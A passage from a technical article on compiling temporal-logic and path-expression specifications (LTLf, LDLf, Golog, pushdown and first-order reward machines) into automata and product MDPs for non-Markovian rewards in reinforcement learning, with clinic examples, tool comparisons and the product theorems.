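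| State | What remains to be done | after a | after b | after c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 (start, accepting) | P0 | q1 | q3 | q0 |
| q1 | P1 | q3 | q2 | q3 |
| q2 | P2 | q1 | q3 | q0 |
| q3 | nothing can repair the trace | q3 | q3 | q3 |

These are the same four states as in the hand-made automaton for the physician, because every set of traces that a DFA can recognize has exactly one minimal DFA, apart from the names of the states. A reader can therefore check a tool's output by compiling the same formula with another tool, minimizing both results and comparing them.

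### When several propositions are true at once

If a, b and c come from detectors, the alphabet has eight letters instead of three. If the agent's first step contains both a and c, ∂ returns ff ∨ P0 ∨ P1, because the step can count as an upload or as a check. If the next step contains only b, the trace can still match only if the first step counts as a check. If the next step contains only c, the trace can still match only if the first step counts as an upload.

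The automaton therefore has to keep both readings open. After minimization it has six states instead of four:

| State | Readings still open | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | P0 | yes |
| s1 | P1 | no |
| s2 | P2 | no |
| s3 | P0 and P1 | yes |
| s4 | P1 and P2 | no |
| s5 | none | no |

With eight letters, the full transition table has 48 entries instead of 12. With the stricter conditions, such as `a ∧ ¬b ∧ ¬c` in place of `a`, the automaton has four states again, and every step where two or more of the propositions are true leads to the sink.

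The number of letters doubles with each additional proposition. Ten propositions give 1,024 letters, and twenty give more than a million. Duret-Lutz and colleagues point out that this growth always happens, whereas the number of states doesn't always reach its worst case. Their tool and several others avoid listing the letters by storing the transitions as multi-terminal binary decision diagrams (MTBDDs). An MTBDD branches on one proposition at a time and skips those that don't affect the next state. For state q1 of the four-state automaton, a single branch on b determines the next state.

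### Loops that use up no step

The rules from 2015 can run forever on a loop whose body may finish without reading a step. The expression `(a*)*` is the simplest case. It means the same as `a*`, but an inner round can consist of zero repetitions of a. Write L for `⟨(a*)*⟩end`. Without the marker, the rule for iteration turns ∂(L, Θ) into

∂(end, Θ) ∨ ∂(⟨a*⟩L, Θ)

and applying the rule to the inner star turns the second part into

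∂(L, Θ) ∨ ∂(⟨a⟩⟨a*⟩L, Θ)

The calculation has returned to ∂(L, Θ) without reading anything, so it never finishes. De Giacomo and Vardi's rules contain a safeguard for loops whose body consists only of tests, such as `(hot?)*`, but it doesn't cover `a*`, because `a` is a step.

In the 2018 version, the outer star puts L inside a marker:

∂(end, Θ) ∨ ∂(⟨a*⟩F[L], Θ)

The inner star can again take zero rounds, which gives ∂(F[L], Θ). This is false by definition, and the calculation stops. The inner star can also read an a, and removing the markers then leaves ⟨a*⟩L. Reading another a from ⟨a*⟩L leads back to it. L and ⟨a*⟩L are both true on the empty trace and have the same continuations, so they merge. The minimal automaton has one accepting state, which loops on a, and a sink for everything else.

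Counting the marker as false does not change the result, because a round that reads no step leaves the path where it was, and the option of stopping the loop already covers that case. For boxes the corresponding value is true, because a box requires its formula to hold at the end of every path, and an empty round adds no new endpoint to check.

Smith and Vardi (2021), in *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, solve the problem differently, by replacing the path expression inside the diamond or box with a small automaton. Each transition carries either a condition, which reads a step of the trace, or a test, which does not. Transitions can also move backwards along the trace, so a formula can refer to the past. Smith and Vardi describe the older construction as the only published one, although Brafman and colleagues had published theirs three years earlier.

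For `(a*)*`, such a path automaton might have two states, r and s. The path starts in r and may stop there. A test that always succeeds leads from r to s, another leads back, and reading an a leads from s to s. The loop from r to s and back is the same empty round as before, but the rule for a diamond makes only one move at a time. At r it offers a choice between checking the rest of the formula here and moving to s, and it does not work out what follows from s until the automaton gets there, so the translation always terminates.

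An automaton running on a trace can still loop forever, so Smith and Vardi must define what such a run means. A diamond fails on such a run because the path it requires never finishes. A box succeeds because the path never reaches a point where the box's condition must hold. The method also works for existing path expressions, since standard algorithms turn regular expressions into automata. A designer who uses it should check the formulas at the end of the trace, because positions in this logic stop at the last step, as they did in De Giacomo and Vardi's original.

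De Giacomo and Favorito build the safeguard into the definition of iteration, so another round counts only if it moves the path forward.

### How large the automaton can get

An NFA state is a set of obligations, and n possible obligations can form 2^n sets, so the NFA can be exponentially larger than the formula. The DFA's states are sets of NFA states, which adds a second exponential. For LTLf, Duret-Lutz and colleagues give an upper bound of 2^(2^n) states for a formula with n subformulas. For ten subformulas, this bound is 2^1,024, which has 309 digits.

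One of the two exponentials is easy to see in a small example. Suppose the formula says that g was true k steps before the end of the trace:

`⟨true*; g; true^(k−1)⟩end`

An NFA needs about k + 1 states. It stays in its first state until it nondeterministically selects one occurrence of g, then counts the remaining steps. A DFA must record whether g was true at each of the last k steps, because any of them might turn out to be the one that matters, depending on when the trace ends. That takes 2^k states, or 1,024 for k = 10 and more than a million for k = 20. No equivalent DFA can have fewer, because two histories that differ at one of those steps get different verdicts if the trace ends when that step is the one that matters.

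A designer can easily overlook that a requirement needs many automaton states. For example, "Reward an upload if the alarm rang exactly ten steps earlier" requires the automaton to remember which of the last ten steps had alarms. "Reward an upload if the alarm has rung at some earlier step" needs only one bit of memory for the alarm. If the exact delay does not matter, leaving it out greatly reduces the number of states.

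Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024) recall in *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* that an LTLf formula can require a DFA of doubly exponential size, while a formula in the corresponding logic with only past operators needs at most an exponential one. The example with g shows that past formulas can still require exponential size, since "g was true ten steps ago" needs the same memory.

The worst case seems to be uncommon in practice. Brafman and colleagues expect most DFAs to be of manageable size and cite 2005 experiments on automata. *DAG Based Compositional Approaches for LTLf to DFA Conversions* (2024) reports that current tools often succeed with large formulas. For procedures with a few steps, the physician example's four states are a better guide to automaton size than the worst-case bound, but a designer should still count the states before training.

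The finished automaton can also reveal mistakes in the formula. The air-conditioning formula that is false on every finite trace compiles into a single state that rejects everything, so the problem is easy to notice. Checking only whether some trace satisfies the formula requires just the NFA, which avoids the second exponential blowup.

### Building only the states that occur

The program can apply ∂ while the agent runs, which is known as progression, so the designer does not have to build the whole automaton in advance. The program stores the set of NFA states that are possible after the trace so far. When a new step arrives, it applies ∂ to each member and collects the resulting states in a new set. Each step yields exactly one new set, so this also performs the subset construction, but only for the sets the agent reaches.

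An episode of 100 steps visits at most 101 sets, so in the example with g and k = 20 the program would store at most 101 of more than a million states. Over thousands of episodes it stores more, but only states that some episode has reached.

The program decides whether the trace so far satisfies the formula by checking whether the current set contains an accepting NFA state. Brafman and colleagues also write that the set must include the state {true}, which has no obligations. That condition is too strict for their own 2018 rules, because after check, update and upload, the set contains the accepting state P0 but not {true}.

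One disadvantage of progression is that equivalent states stay separate, because minimization needs the complete automaton. In the patient example, the agent would treat {P0} and {P0, ff} as different situations and have to learn the same behaviour in each. Simple rewriting removes much of this duplication. If the program drops ff from every "or", only the four states of the minimal automaton remain in this example. Duret-Lutz and colleagues use several such simplifications and treat two formulas as one if they are equivalent by the rules of "and", "or" and "not" alone.

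Progression can also fail to detect when a trace can no longer satisfy the specification. Suppose one requirement says that the agent must upload at some point, `⟨true*⟩c`, and another that it must never upload, `[true*; c]ff`. As long as the agent does not upload, progression carries both requirements over to the next step without detecting that they contradict each other. A complete DFA shows the contradiction, because no path leads from the current state to an accepting one. For a short procedure, building and minimizing the whole automaton is therefore usually better.

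### Tools

The main practical tool for path expressions is Lydia, which De Giacomo and Favorito wrote in C++. It accepts both LTLf and LDLf. It builds a DFA for each of the innermost parts of the formula and then combines them, whereas ∂ works from the outside in. For ⟨φ⟩ψ, for example, it takes the automaton for ψ and adds a new start state, with a transition to the old start state if φ is true and to a sink otherwise. It minimizes the result after every operation.

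A test inside a loop may concern steps that come long after the current round of the loop, so an automaton for the body alone would stop reading too early. In such cases, Lydia uses rules like those for ∂, but inserts the automata already built for the tests. When loops are nested, each star may cause another exponential increase during the construction, but the final automaton, once minimized, still stays within the doubly exponential bound.

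De Giacomo and Favorito tested Lydia on a laptop with 16 GB of memory and a limit of 300 seconds per formula. Lydia finished 19 of the 24 formulas about the game of Nim. Lisa, a tool that splits a formula only where its outermost parts are joined by "and", finished 16, and an approach that first translated the formulas into another logic for the older tool MONA finished one. In the group whose names suggest four heaps, Lydia took 9 seconds and Lisa took 110 on the hardest formula both could handle. On the largest formulas about binary counters, Lydia ran out of memory but Lisa did not.

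All of these formulas were in LTLf, and Lydia translated them into LDLf before compiling them. The translation produces only loops of the form "test, then any step", never one star directly inside another as in `((a; b)*; c)*`, so the timings are only a rough guide for procedures. The designer compiles a formula once, before training, so even a few minutes would rarely matter, but running out of memory would.

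FLLOAT is a Python library for LTLf and LDLf. Its documentation, WhiteMech's *References*, recommends the papers by De Giacomo and Vardi and by Brafman and colleagues as background, so the library suits readers who want to follow the algorithm in code.

Most recent development concerns LTLf alone, and much of it is for synthesis, which means constructing a controller that satisfies a formula whatever its environment does. LydiaSyft, one of these synthesis tools, can run from the command line or be included in a C++ program, according to WhiteMech's *LydiaSyft* page. *LydiaSyft* (2024), a version archived for a conference, was still an alpha release.

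In version 2.14 of Spot, an open-source library for temporal logic and automata, Duret-Lutz and colleagues added `ltlf2dfa`, which translates LTLf formulas into DFAs, and `ltlfsynt`, which solves LTLf synthesis problems. Their translation works much like ∂ but computes the result for all letters at once in a decision diagram. `ltlfsynt` builds the automaton on the fly and stops as soon as the answer is clear. With a limit of 15 minutes per problem, even its basic configuration solved more problems than any of seven competing tools, including Lydia, Lisa and LydiaSyft. Each problem was to decide whether a suitable controller exists, so the comparison does not measure how long each tool takes to produce a complete DFA.

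*On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) extends Spot's `ltlfsynt` to controllers that cannot see all of their inputs. *Teaching LTL and ω-automata with Spot* (2026) lists LTLf and DFAs among the library's recent additions.

`ltlf2dfa` attaches acceptance to transitions instead of states, and its automata never accept the empty trace. According to its manual, Spot's *LTLF2DFA*, the usual output formats do not support DFAs properly, so the tool converts the result into an automaton for infinite sequences before printing it. Someone using the tool for rewards would have to convert it back. Lydia or FLLOAT is more direct for the physician's procedure as a path expression.

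## Choosing between temporal logic, path expressions and programs

A designer can often write the same procedure as a temporal formula, a path expression or a program. If all three describe the same traces, they have the same minimal automaton, so the agent's reward does not depend on the language. The choice still matters because some languages cannot express certain procedures, some make mistakes harder to spot, and some require more computation to build the automaton.

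### Counting steps in a cycle

Brafman and colleagues recall that LTLf describes exactly the star-free regular languages, while LDLf describes all regular languages. A star-free expression can use choice, sequence and negation, but not iteration (the star). Negation can still express many patterns that would otherwise need iteration. For example, "no upload at any step" is the negation of "anything, then an upload, then anything", and "anything" is the negation of an expression that matches nothing.

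Star-free expressions cannot count in a repeating cycle. Suppose the agent has to inspect the storeroom at every second step and may also inspect it at other times. With i for "the agent inspects", the path expression is short:

`⟨(true; i)*; (true + tt?)⟩end`

The last part of the expression lets the trace stop halfway through a pair. The automaton has one state in which the next step can be anything, one in which the next step must be an inspection, and a sink for traces that break the rule. No LTLf formula has the same meaning, because if the agent inspects at every step, the trace doesn't show whether the current step is odd or even, and LTLf has no operator that keeps track of it.

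A classical result from automata theory is that an LTLf formula can describe a procedure exactly when no word, read repeatedly, moves the procedure's minimal automaton around a cycle of two or more states. In the example, repeating the one-letter word i moves the automaton back and forth between its first two states, so no LTLf formula describes the procedure.

A small change to the rule makes LTLf sufficient. If the agent must inspect at every second step and never in between, the formula is

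¬i ∧ □(¬i → ●i) ∧ □(i → ●¬i)

because each step now shows what the next one has to be. The designer can also keep the original rule and add a proposition `odd` to the labelling function, true at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on. The formula is then □(odd → i), and the detector does the counting.

### The patient record in LTLf

The patient-record procedure does not need the extra power of LDLf. For `⟨((a; b)*; c)*⟩end`, Brafman and colleagues give an equivalent LTLf formula that joins five requirements with "and":

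| Part of the formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ¬b W a | There is no update before the first check. |
| □(b → ○(¬b W a)) | After an update the trace continues, with no further update before the next check. |
| □((c ∧ ○true) → ◇c) | If an upload is not the last step, there is an upload now or later. |
| □(a → ○b) | An update directly follows every check. |
| □(b → ○(c ∨ a)) | An upload or another check directly follows every update. |

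The third part is true of every trace, because "now or later" includes the upload that has just happened. The intended requirement was probably ○◇c, a further upload after this one, but that would also be redundant. A check must be followed by an update, and an update by another step, so only an upload can come last. A designer can find redundant parts by compiling the formula with and without the suspect part and comparing the minimal automata.

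The translation also assumes that exactly one of a, b and c is true at each step. If the agent uploads and then does nothing for a step, the LTLf formula is true but the path expression does not match. Adding □(a ∨ b ∨ c) to the formula removes this difference.

Brafman and colleagues correctly warn that the LTLf version can become much more complex, or may not exist at all, when a, b and c can be true together. Their example, the limit case in which all three are always true, does not show this, because `((true; true)*; true)*` matches traces of every length and is therefore equivalent to an LTLf formula that is always true. A better example is an agent that updates the record while it checks the patient, so that a and b are true at the same step and c is not. If a series of such steps is followed by an upload, the trace matches the path expression only if the series has an even number of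 steps, because they must count alternately as checks and updates, and LTLf cannot express that the number is even.

But hardly any clinic would want that rule. The stricter conditions described earlier, such as `a ∧ ¬b ∧ ¬c`, are a better solution than a more expressive language.

The robot that needs a new permission for every entry to a restricted area is a similar case. Brafman and colleagues say that their path expression for it cannot easily be rewritten in LTLf. If permission and entry never happen at the same step, it can:

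(¬restr W perm) ∧ □(restr → ●(¬restr W perm))

This is the formula for a fresh update before every upload, with different propositions. People who model business processes call the pattern alternate precedence. If both propositions can be true at the same step, the LTLf formula and the path expression accept different traces. A single step with both satisfies the LTLf formula but not the path expression, which requires the permission at an earlier step. Two such steps in a row satisfy both, and three satisfy only the LTLf formula, because the path expression again accepts only an even number of them.

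The designer should also check whether `restr` is true whenever the robot is inside the area or only when it enters. In the first case, the robot needs a new permission for every step it spends there.

For procedures like these, readability is a better reason than expressive power to choose LDLf. The path expression shows the steps in order, while the LTLf formula spreads them over several requirements that the reader has to combine. A standing rule such as "the agent eventually serves every request" is shorter in LTLf. LDLf can express both procedures and standing rules, and join them with "and", without increasing the worst-case complexity. The practical reason to choose LTLf is that more tools support it.

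### Describing the past

The designer can also describe what has happened up to now. Pure-past LTL replaces the future operators with operators such as Y ("at the previous step") and H ("at every step so far"), and evaluates a formula at the last step of the trace. If exactly one of the three actions happens at each step, the patient-record procedure becomes

c ∧ H(b ↔ Y a)

The formula means that the agent is uploading now and that, so far, it has updated a record exactly when the previous step was a check. It covers every trace the path expression allows except the empty one, and is much shorter than the five-part version.

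Tracking the formula requires storing only two facts: whether the last step was a check, and whether the rule inside H has held so far. Together with the current step, these determine whether the formula is true now. In general, one bit per temporal operator is enough, so the automaton is at most exponential in the size of the formula, whereas with LTLf it can be doubly exponential.

Pure-past LTL is as expressive as LTLf, even though its automata are smaller. Brafman and colleagues point out that a past formula is an LTLf formula read over the reversed trace, and reversing every word in a star-free language gives another star-free language. So pure-past LTL cannot express the storeroom rule either. It suits rewards given when something has been achieved, and Bacchus and colleagues used past operators for such rewards in 1996. It is less convenient for instructions, because the reader has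 to turn "after a check, update the record" into a statement about what preceded each update.

### Golog programs

Hector Levesque and four colleagues introduced Golog in 1997 as a compromise between planning from scratch and programming in which "every little step must be specified". A Golog program can leave open which branch to take (the vertical bar, as in `a | b`), how often to repeat something (the star), and which object to use (the operator π).

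Baier and colleagues illustrate this with a program for booking a trip. It picks a flight and a way of paying, and books the flight. For a business trip it then books a luxury hotel, and for any other trip it picks a hotel and a way of paying. The program fixes the order of these steps, but a planner chooses the flight, the hotel and how to pay for them. If the budget is limited, the planner has to look ahead so that the flight leaves enough money for the hotel.

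If a Golog program doesn't use π, procedures or concurrency, each of its constructs has a direct counterpart in path expressions. But Golog cannot negate a program or require two programs at once. Suppose the agent must also never upload during maintenance. In LDLf, the designer adds `∧ [true*; (maintenance ∧ c)]ff` and leaves the procedure unchanged. In Golog, the programmer has to put the test `¬maintenance?` before every upload, which is easy to forget in a long program.

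### Compiling programs for planners

Baier and colleagues wanted existing planners to follow such programs without any change to their code. Their 2007 compiler takes a program and a planning problem, and produces a new planning problem whose plans all follow the program. It works in four steps:

1. It numbers the points in the program and adds a variable `state` that records the current point.
2. It restricts each action to the points where the program allows it. In the program "check, then update", a check is possible only at point 0 and changes `state` to 1, and an update is possible only at point 1.
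3. It adds bookkeeping actions that do nothing in the world. Some test the condition of an "if" or "while", some jump from one point to another, and others release the object chosen by π.
4. It adds the final point of the program to the goal, so the planner has to complete the program.

A program adds at most about k times its own size to the planning problem, where k is the nesting depth of its π choices. By contrast, Baier and colleagues note that translating full LTL into a planning problem can take exponential space.

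They tested the compiler on 30 problems from each of three standard domains. Two configurations combined the program with a heuristic, an estimate of how far a state is from the goal. The "basic" heuristic ignored the program, while "H-ops" took it into account. A "blind" search followed the program without a heuristic. The table gives the number of problems solved.

| Domain | Heuristic, no program | Program, basic heuristic | Program, H-ops | Program, blind search |
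|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks | 9 | 15 | 14 | 3 |
| Rovers | 10 | 28 | 22 | 30 |
| Storage | 18 | 20 | 21 | 20 |

A program helped in every domain, but in the trucks domain only when combined with a heuristic. Blind search solved all the rover problems, but its plans were on average about 1.5 times as long as the shortest ones found. Plans made without a program were even longer in two of the domains. In the storage domain they averaged 4.4 times the shortest length.

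These programs mostly described good ways to reach the goal, whereas a procedural constraint may rule out the plan that a planner would otherwise choose. Baier and colleagues also tried programs that impose such constraints, allowing the planner to use only one hoist in the storage domain. In some of these cases, H-ops outperformed the basic heuristic by orders of magnitude. It is therefore risky to ignore the program in the heuristic estimate when the program requires something the planner would not otherwise do.

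*ConGolog, Sin Trans* (Fritz, Baier and McIlraith, 2008) extends the method to ConGolog, a version of Golog with concurrency. Its compiler also handles procedures that call themselves. Concurrency in ConGolog means interleaving, so `a ‖ (b; c)` allows the orders abc, bac and bca.

The ‖ operator saves a great deal of writing. Suppose the agent has to check five patients and update each one's record, and may switch between patients at any time. The program is five short sequences joined by ‖, but it allows 113,400 orders of the ten actions. An automaton for it needs 243 states, not counting the sink state, because each patient can be unchecked, checked or finished.

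Fritz and colleagues track concurrent threads with a Petri net, which resembles an automaton that can be in several states at once. A token marks each thread's place in the program, and a stack stores the points to which procedures must return. The size of the compiled theory is at most quadratic in the size of the program, even with loops, recursion and concurrency. However, the usual input language for planners has no unbounded data structures, so a designer who wants to use an ordinary planner must limit recursion depth and the number of threads, or do without these features.

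### Programs with a small deterministic graph

In 2026, De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues compared Golog directly with LDLf in *Reactive Synthesis for Golog Specifications in the Propositional Situation Calculus*. They look for a strategy that completes a program whatever the environment does. The agent makes the choices the program leaves open, and the environment determines the outcome of each action.

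The programs are restricted so that the trace always determines what remains to be done. The program `(a; b) | (a; c)` violates this condition because, after `a`, the rest could be `b` or `c`. The equivalent program `a; (b | c)` satisfies it. So does `(a; e?; b) | (a; ¬e?; c)`, because the tests after `a` rule out one of the branches.

De Giacomo and colleagues call a program syntactically situation-determined if it passes their check, which uses only the program and no model of the environment. If an action can leave two different remaining programs, either the conditions for taking it in the two ways must be mutually exclusive, or the conditions under which the two remainders can continue or stop must be. Every program reachable from the original must also pass the check.

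Such programs can also include procedures, but a procedure call may appear only at the very end of a branch, and the branch must do something before the call. This is tail recursion, which needs no stack because the call works like a jump to another part of the program. For example, one procedure in the paper stops if all blocks are on the table, and otherwise unstacks a block and calls itself.

With tail recursion, situation-determined programs can describe every regular language, which makes them as expressive as LDLf. The proof turns each state of a deterministic automaton into a procedure. Each branch of the procedure takes an action, tests the result and calls the procedure for the next state. Without recursion, such programs can describe only some regular languages.

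The program graph replaces the automaton. Its nodes are the programs that can remain to be executed after some steps, and its edges are actions with their conditions. Each node also has a condition under which the agent may stop. After simplification, the graph for the patient-record program has three nodes: the whole program, "update, then continue", and "either another check or an upload". They correspond to the first three states of the minimal automaton. The graph has no sink because forbidden actions have no edge.

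The graph's size is linear in the size of the program, so for a fixed environment De Giacomo and colleagues can find a strategy in linear time. LDLf may first require building an automaton whose size is doubly exponential in the size of the formula. Both approaches still take time exponential in the size of the environment's description.

### How much the restriction costs

The comparison leaves out the work a programmer may have to do to make a program situation-determined. For example, `(a | b)*; a`, where `a` is a check and `b` is an update, allows any series of checks and updates that ends with a check. It is not situation-determined, because each check could be either the last one or another round of the loop. The programmer can instead write `b*; a; (b*; a)*`, which is situation-determined and allows the same traces.

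Requiring the second-to-last action to be a check (`a`) is harder. The obvious program, `(a | b)*; a; (a | b)`, fails the check on programs, and no equivalent program that uses only sequence, choice and iteration passes. The programmer needs four procedures, one for each combination of the last two actions.

If the check has to come k actions from the end, the number of procedures in this construction grows to 2^k, and any other program for the requirement must grow at the same rate. The paper does not state this, but it follows from the fact that the size of its graphs is linear in the size of the program. For a requirement on actions alone, the graph is a deterministic automaton, which here needs at least 2^k states, as in the earlier example with g. In bad cases, the programmer has to do by hand the determinization that an LDLf tool would do automatically, and the linear bound applies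 only to the enlarged program.

The patient-record program passes the check unchanged, and many ordinary procedures probably would too. But the LDLf automaton for such procedures is usually small as well. The doubly exponential growth did not appear in the sizes De Giacomo and colleagues report for a warehouse robot with two to six shelves. With six shelves, the automaton for a program that repeatedly chose among subtasks had 27 states when the program was written in Golog and 33 when it was written in LDLf. With the subtasks in a fixed order, the numbers were 32 and 33.

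Golog was nevertheless often faster. The experiments ran on a laptop with 16 GB of memory and a 600-second time limit. Each problem came with three kinds of program: one that allowed any action at any time, one that repeatedly chose a subtask, and one with a fixed order of subtasks. The table shows roughly how large the problems became before the Golog tool ran out of time.

| Domain | Any action | Choice of subtask | Fixed order |
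|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks to unstack | about 8 | about 8 | 11 |
| Shelves in the warehouse | 7 | 21 | at least 29 |
| Dishes to collect from 9 rooms | 6 to 7 | 6 to 7 | more than 30 |

When any action was allowed, Golog and LDLf performed about equally. In the warehouse, Golog with a choice of subtasks outperformed even the LDLf version with a fixed order. De Giacomo and colleagues attribute the difference to structure rather than size, since the Golog graph includes the preconditions of actions and so removes impossible behaviour early. The largest gains came from programs with a fixed order, in which the programmer had already made most decisions.

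Anyone who reuses the translation from Golog to LDLf should check how it handles the end of the trace. The test programs end by testing the goal, so they translate to `⟨ρ; goal?⟩end`. Like a loop at the end of a program, this formula is unsatisfiable under the 2018 definitions if `goal` is a condition on a step. The LDLf tool solved problems, so its code presumably treats the end of the trace differently. With the `stop` action, a designer can write `⟨ρ; goal?; stop⟩end`, which tests the goal in the state where the agent stops.

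### Nested tasks

Regular languages cannot express some procedures because the agent has to remember an unlimited amount. In ConGolog, a program can start any number of copies of "check, then update" and interleave them. Even if the patients are interchangeable, an automaton would have to count the updates still due, and a finite automaton can count only up to a fixed number.

Nested tasks are another example. Suppose an urgent case can interrupt any task, another can interrupt that one, and the agent must later resume the interrupted tasks in reverse order. For such cases, *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack to a reward machine, a finite automaton that outputs rewards on its transitions. The stack is a pile of symbols, and the machine can read and remove only the top one.

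Their main example is an agent that searches a maze for treasure and has to return by the same path. On the way in, the machine puts each move on the stack. On the way out, the agent must make the opposite of the top move, and the machine then removes that move from the stack.

In an episode of limited length, a finite automaton could do the same, but it would need different states for different paths. With four directions and up to 20 moves, there are about 1.5 trillion possible stacks. An agent that sees the whole stack must similarly learn what to do for each one. Varricchione and colleagues therefore also let agents see only the top k symbols. In the maze, one symbol is enough, since it determines the next move back.

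The experiments used a simple table-based method to train agents on mazes of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells. The agent that saw only the stack's top symbol learned the task in all three sizes, while the agent that saw the full stack learned it only in the smallest.

Varricchione and colleagues also tested counting reward automata, which use counters instead of a stack. With two or more counters, these can express more tasks than a pushdown machine. In the mazes, however, one of the two counter agents succeeded only in the smallest maze, and the other never succeeded. This is partly because the experiment used the counters to store the whole path as one number, and updating it took so many operations that episodes probably ended early because of a time limit. In a task where the agent only had to see two events equally often, the better counter agent performed about as well as the agent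 that saw the top of the stack.

For a clinic, limiting how deeply tasks can nest is often a simpler solution. With three kinds of task and at most four interrupted at once, there are 121 possible stacks, which a finite automaton can handle.

### Objects and properties

Propositional languages also become awkward when a rule concerns many objects. In *FORM*, Ardon, Parac and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that has to visit all yellow checkpoints, then any blue one, then the goal. An ordinary reward machine needs a state for each set of yellow checkpoints the agent may have visited. With ten yellow checkpoints, there are 1,024 such sets. If the map gains another yellow checkpoint, the designer has to build a new machine.

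First-order reward machines use "for all" and "there is" in the conditions on their transitions. For example, one transition can require a visit to every yellow checkpoint, the next a visit to some blue checkpoint, and the last a visit to the goal. The machine keeps a buffer of everything observed since it entered its current state. The "all yellow checkpoints" condition becomes true when the buffer contains each of them, even if the agent visited them at different times. The "some blue checkpoint" condition depends only on the latest observation.

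The diagram stays small because the buffer stores what the states previously stored, so the machine's state alone may not be enough for the agent to choose where to go next. Unless the environment shows which checkpoints the agent has already visited, the agent also needs the part of the buffer that records them.

First-order labels still let an agent check one patient and update another's record, because in the definition by Ardon and colleagues, "for all" and "there is" apply to one condition at a time. One transition can require the agent to check some patient, and the next can require it to update some patient's record, but the two patients can be different. Requiring the same patient still takes Golog's π or a path expression with one branch per patient.

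### Other kinds of objective

All these languages judge whether a trace follows a rule, but a designer may also care about average performance or risk. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways to state an objective. They proved that reward machines, linear temporal logic and long-run average reward can each express a task that the other two cannot. They found no formalism that was both more expressive than the rest and easy to optimize with current methods. In the clinic, a formula can require a check before each update, but it cannot by itself express the goal of treating as many patients per hour as possible.

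## Turning the automaton into a reward

An automaton only accepts or rejects a trace, so the designer still has to assign a reward to each outcome. Brafman and colleagues write the reward as a set of pairs (φ1, r1), …, (φm, rm) of a formula and a number. After every step, the agent receives ri for each formula φi that its trace so far satisfies. If the trace satisfies two formulas worth 5 and 2, the agent receives 7 for that step. A number ri can be negative, in which case φi describes behaviour to avoid.

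To make this reward usable for standard methods, the product MDP adds the automaton's state to the agent's state.

### The product MDP

Suppose the designer has compiled each formula φi into a minimal DFA with states Qi, transition function δi and accepting states Fi. The product MDP then looks like this:

| Part | Definition |
|---|---|
| States | (q1, …, qm, s), with one state from each automaton and one from the original MDP |
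| Start | every automaton in its starting state, the original MDP in its own |
| Actions | the same as before |
| Transitions | Action a leads from (q1, …, qm, s) to (q1′, …, qm′, s′) with the original probability of reaching s′ from s, provided that every automaton moves from qi to qi′ when it reads this step. Otherwise the probability is 0. |
| Reward | the sum of ri over all automata whose new state qi′ is in Fi, plus whatever the original MDP already paid |

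The clinic's MDP has two states and the patient-record automaton has four, so their product has eight. If the agent checks a waiting patient at the start, it moves from (q0, patient waiting) to (q1, room empty) with probability 0.7 and to (q1, patient waiting) with probability 0.3. The automaton moves to q1 in both cases because only the environment is random.

An ordinary reward could not distinguish the empty room before an update from the empty room before an upload. These are now two different states, (q1, room empty) and (q2, room empty), so a policy that depends only on the current state can choose a different action in each.

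### The equivalence theorem

Brafman and colleagues prove that the product is equivalent to the original process with its reward on traces. They use a definition from Bacchus and colleagues' 1996 paper, which connects the two processes by two mappings. The mapping σ turns an original state into a product state by adding the automata's starting states, and τ turns a product state back into an original one by dropping the automaton states. Equivalence requires the following:

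1. Applying σ and then τ returns the original state.
2. If an action can lead from s1 to s2 in the original process, then from every product state that matches s1 it leads to exactly one product state that matches s2, with the same probability.
3. Matching runs earn the same reward at every step.

The second condition holds because the automata are deterministic, so each has only one possible next state at each step. The third holds because each automaton accepts exactly the traces that satisfy its formula.

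In *Implementation and Comparison of Solution Methods for Decision Processes with Non-Markovian Rewards*, Gretton, Price and Thiébaux (2003) explain that the possible state sequences of the product and the original process correspond one to one, and that matching policies have identical values. An optimal policy for the product is therefore also optimal for the original problem. To use it there, the agent runs the automata on its trace and does what the policy prescribes for the current automaton states and environment state, so the automata have to keep running after training.

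The theorem guarantees that the product gives exactly the rewards that the designer's pairs specify, but an agent that maximizes these rewards may still not follow the procedure. Whether it does depends on the formula and on the timing and size of the rewards.

### The minimality theorem

Brafman and colleagues also prove that if each automaton is minimal, the product is minimal too. Suppose two different combinations of automaton states always led to the same rewards. The same formulas would then have to be satisfied in both, immediately and after every possible continuation. Since the combinations differ in the state of at least one automaton, that automaton would have two different states that accept the same continuations, which a minimal automaton cannot have.

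The argument treats the formulas separately, so the product must record which of them are satisfied, not just their total reward. Keeping them separate also lets the designer add a requirement later by attaching one more minimal automaton, without rebuilding the rest. But the automaton sizes multiply, so three procedures with four automaton states each can make the MDP up to 64 times as large.

The minimal product automaton may still contain states that never occur, because the theorem rules out only duplicates. Suppose the designer gives a reward of 5 while the trace satisfies the patient-record formula and −2 while it does not, using the pairs (φ, 5) and (¬φ, −2). Both automata have four states and the same transitions, and differ only in which states accept. Their product has 16 combinations, no two of which are equivalent. But the two automata are always in corresponding states, so only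 four combinations ever occur. The designer can avoid the other 12 by generating product states only as the agent reaches them. Brafman and colleagues find it attractive to minimize the automata before generating the product this way, because the formulas are usually much smaller than the MDP.

The theorem also doesn't account for what the environment makes possible. If the clinic's server breaks down for good and the agent can no longer upload, it can earn nothing more from the formula, whatever state the automaton is in. A truly minimal MDP would merge the four states, but the product keeps them separate. Thiébaux and colleagues call an MDP blind minimal if it merges states only when they agree on all conceivable continuations, whereas true minimality compares only the feasible ones. In their 2017 version, Brafman and colleagues claimed blind minimality for states built by progression.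 A year later they wrote that they could not claim it and could only speculate about similar guarantees.

### Old state or new state

In the 2018 paper, each step of the trace consists of a state and the action that the agent takes in it, so the automaton has to read both. However, the printed definition of the product has δi(qi, s), with the old state and no action, while the proof has δ(q, ai), with the action and no state. Taken literally, the definition makes the formula's reward independent of the action just chosen. The patient-record automaton would read no check, update or upload, and would enter its sink at the first step. The version that matches the paper's traces is δi(qi, s ∪ {a}), where {a} contains the proposition for the action. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) defines the transition correctly, with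 a labelling function L(s, a) of both the state and the action.

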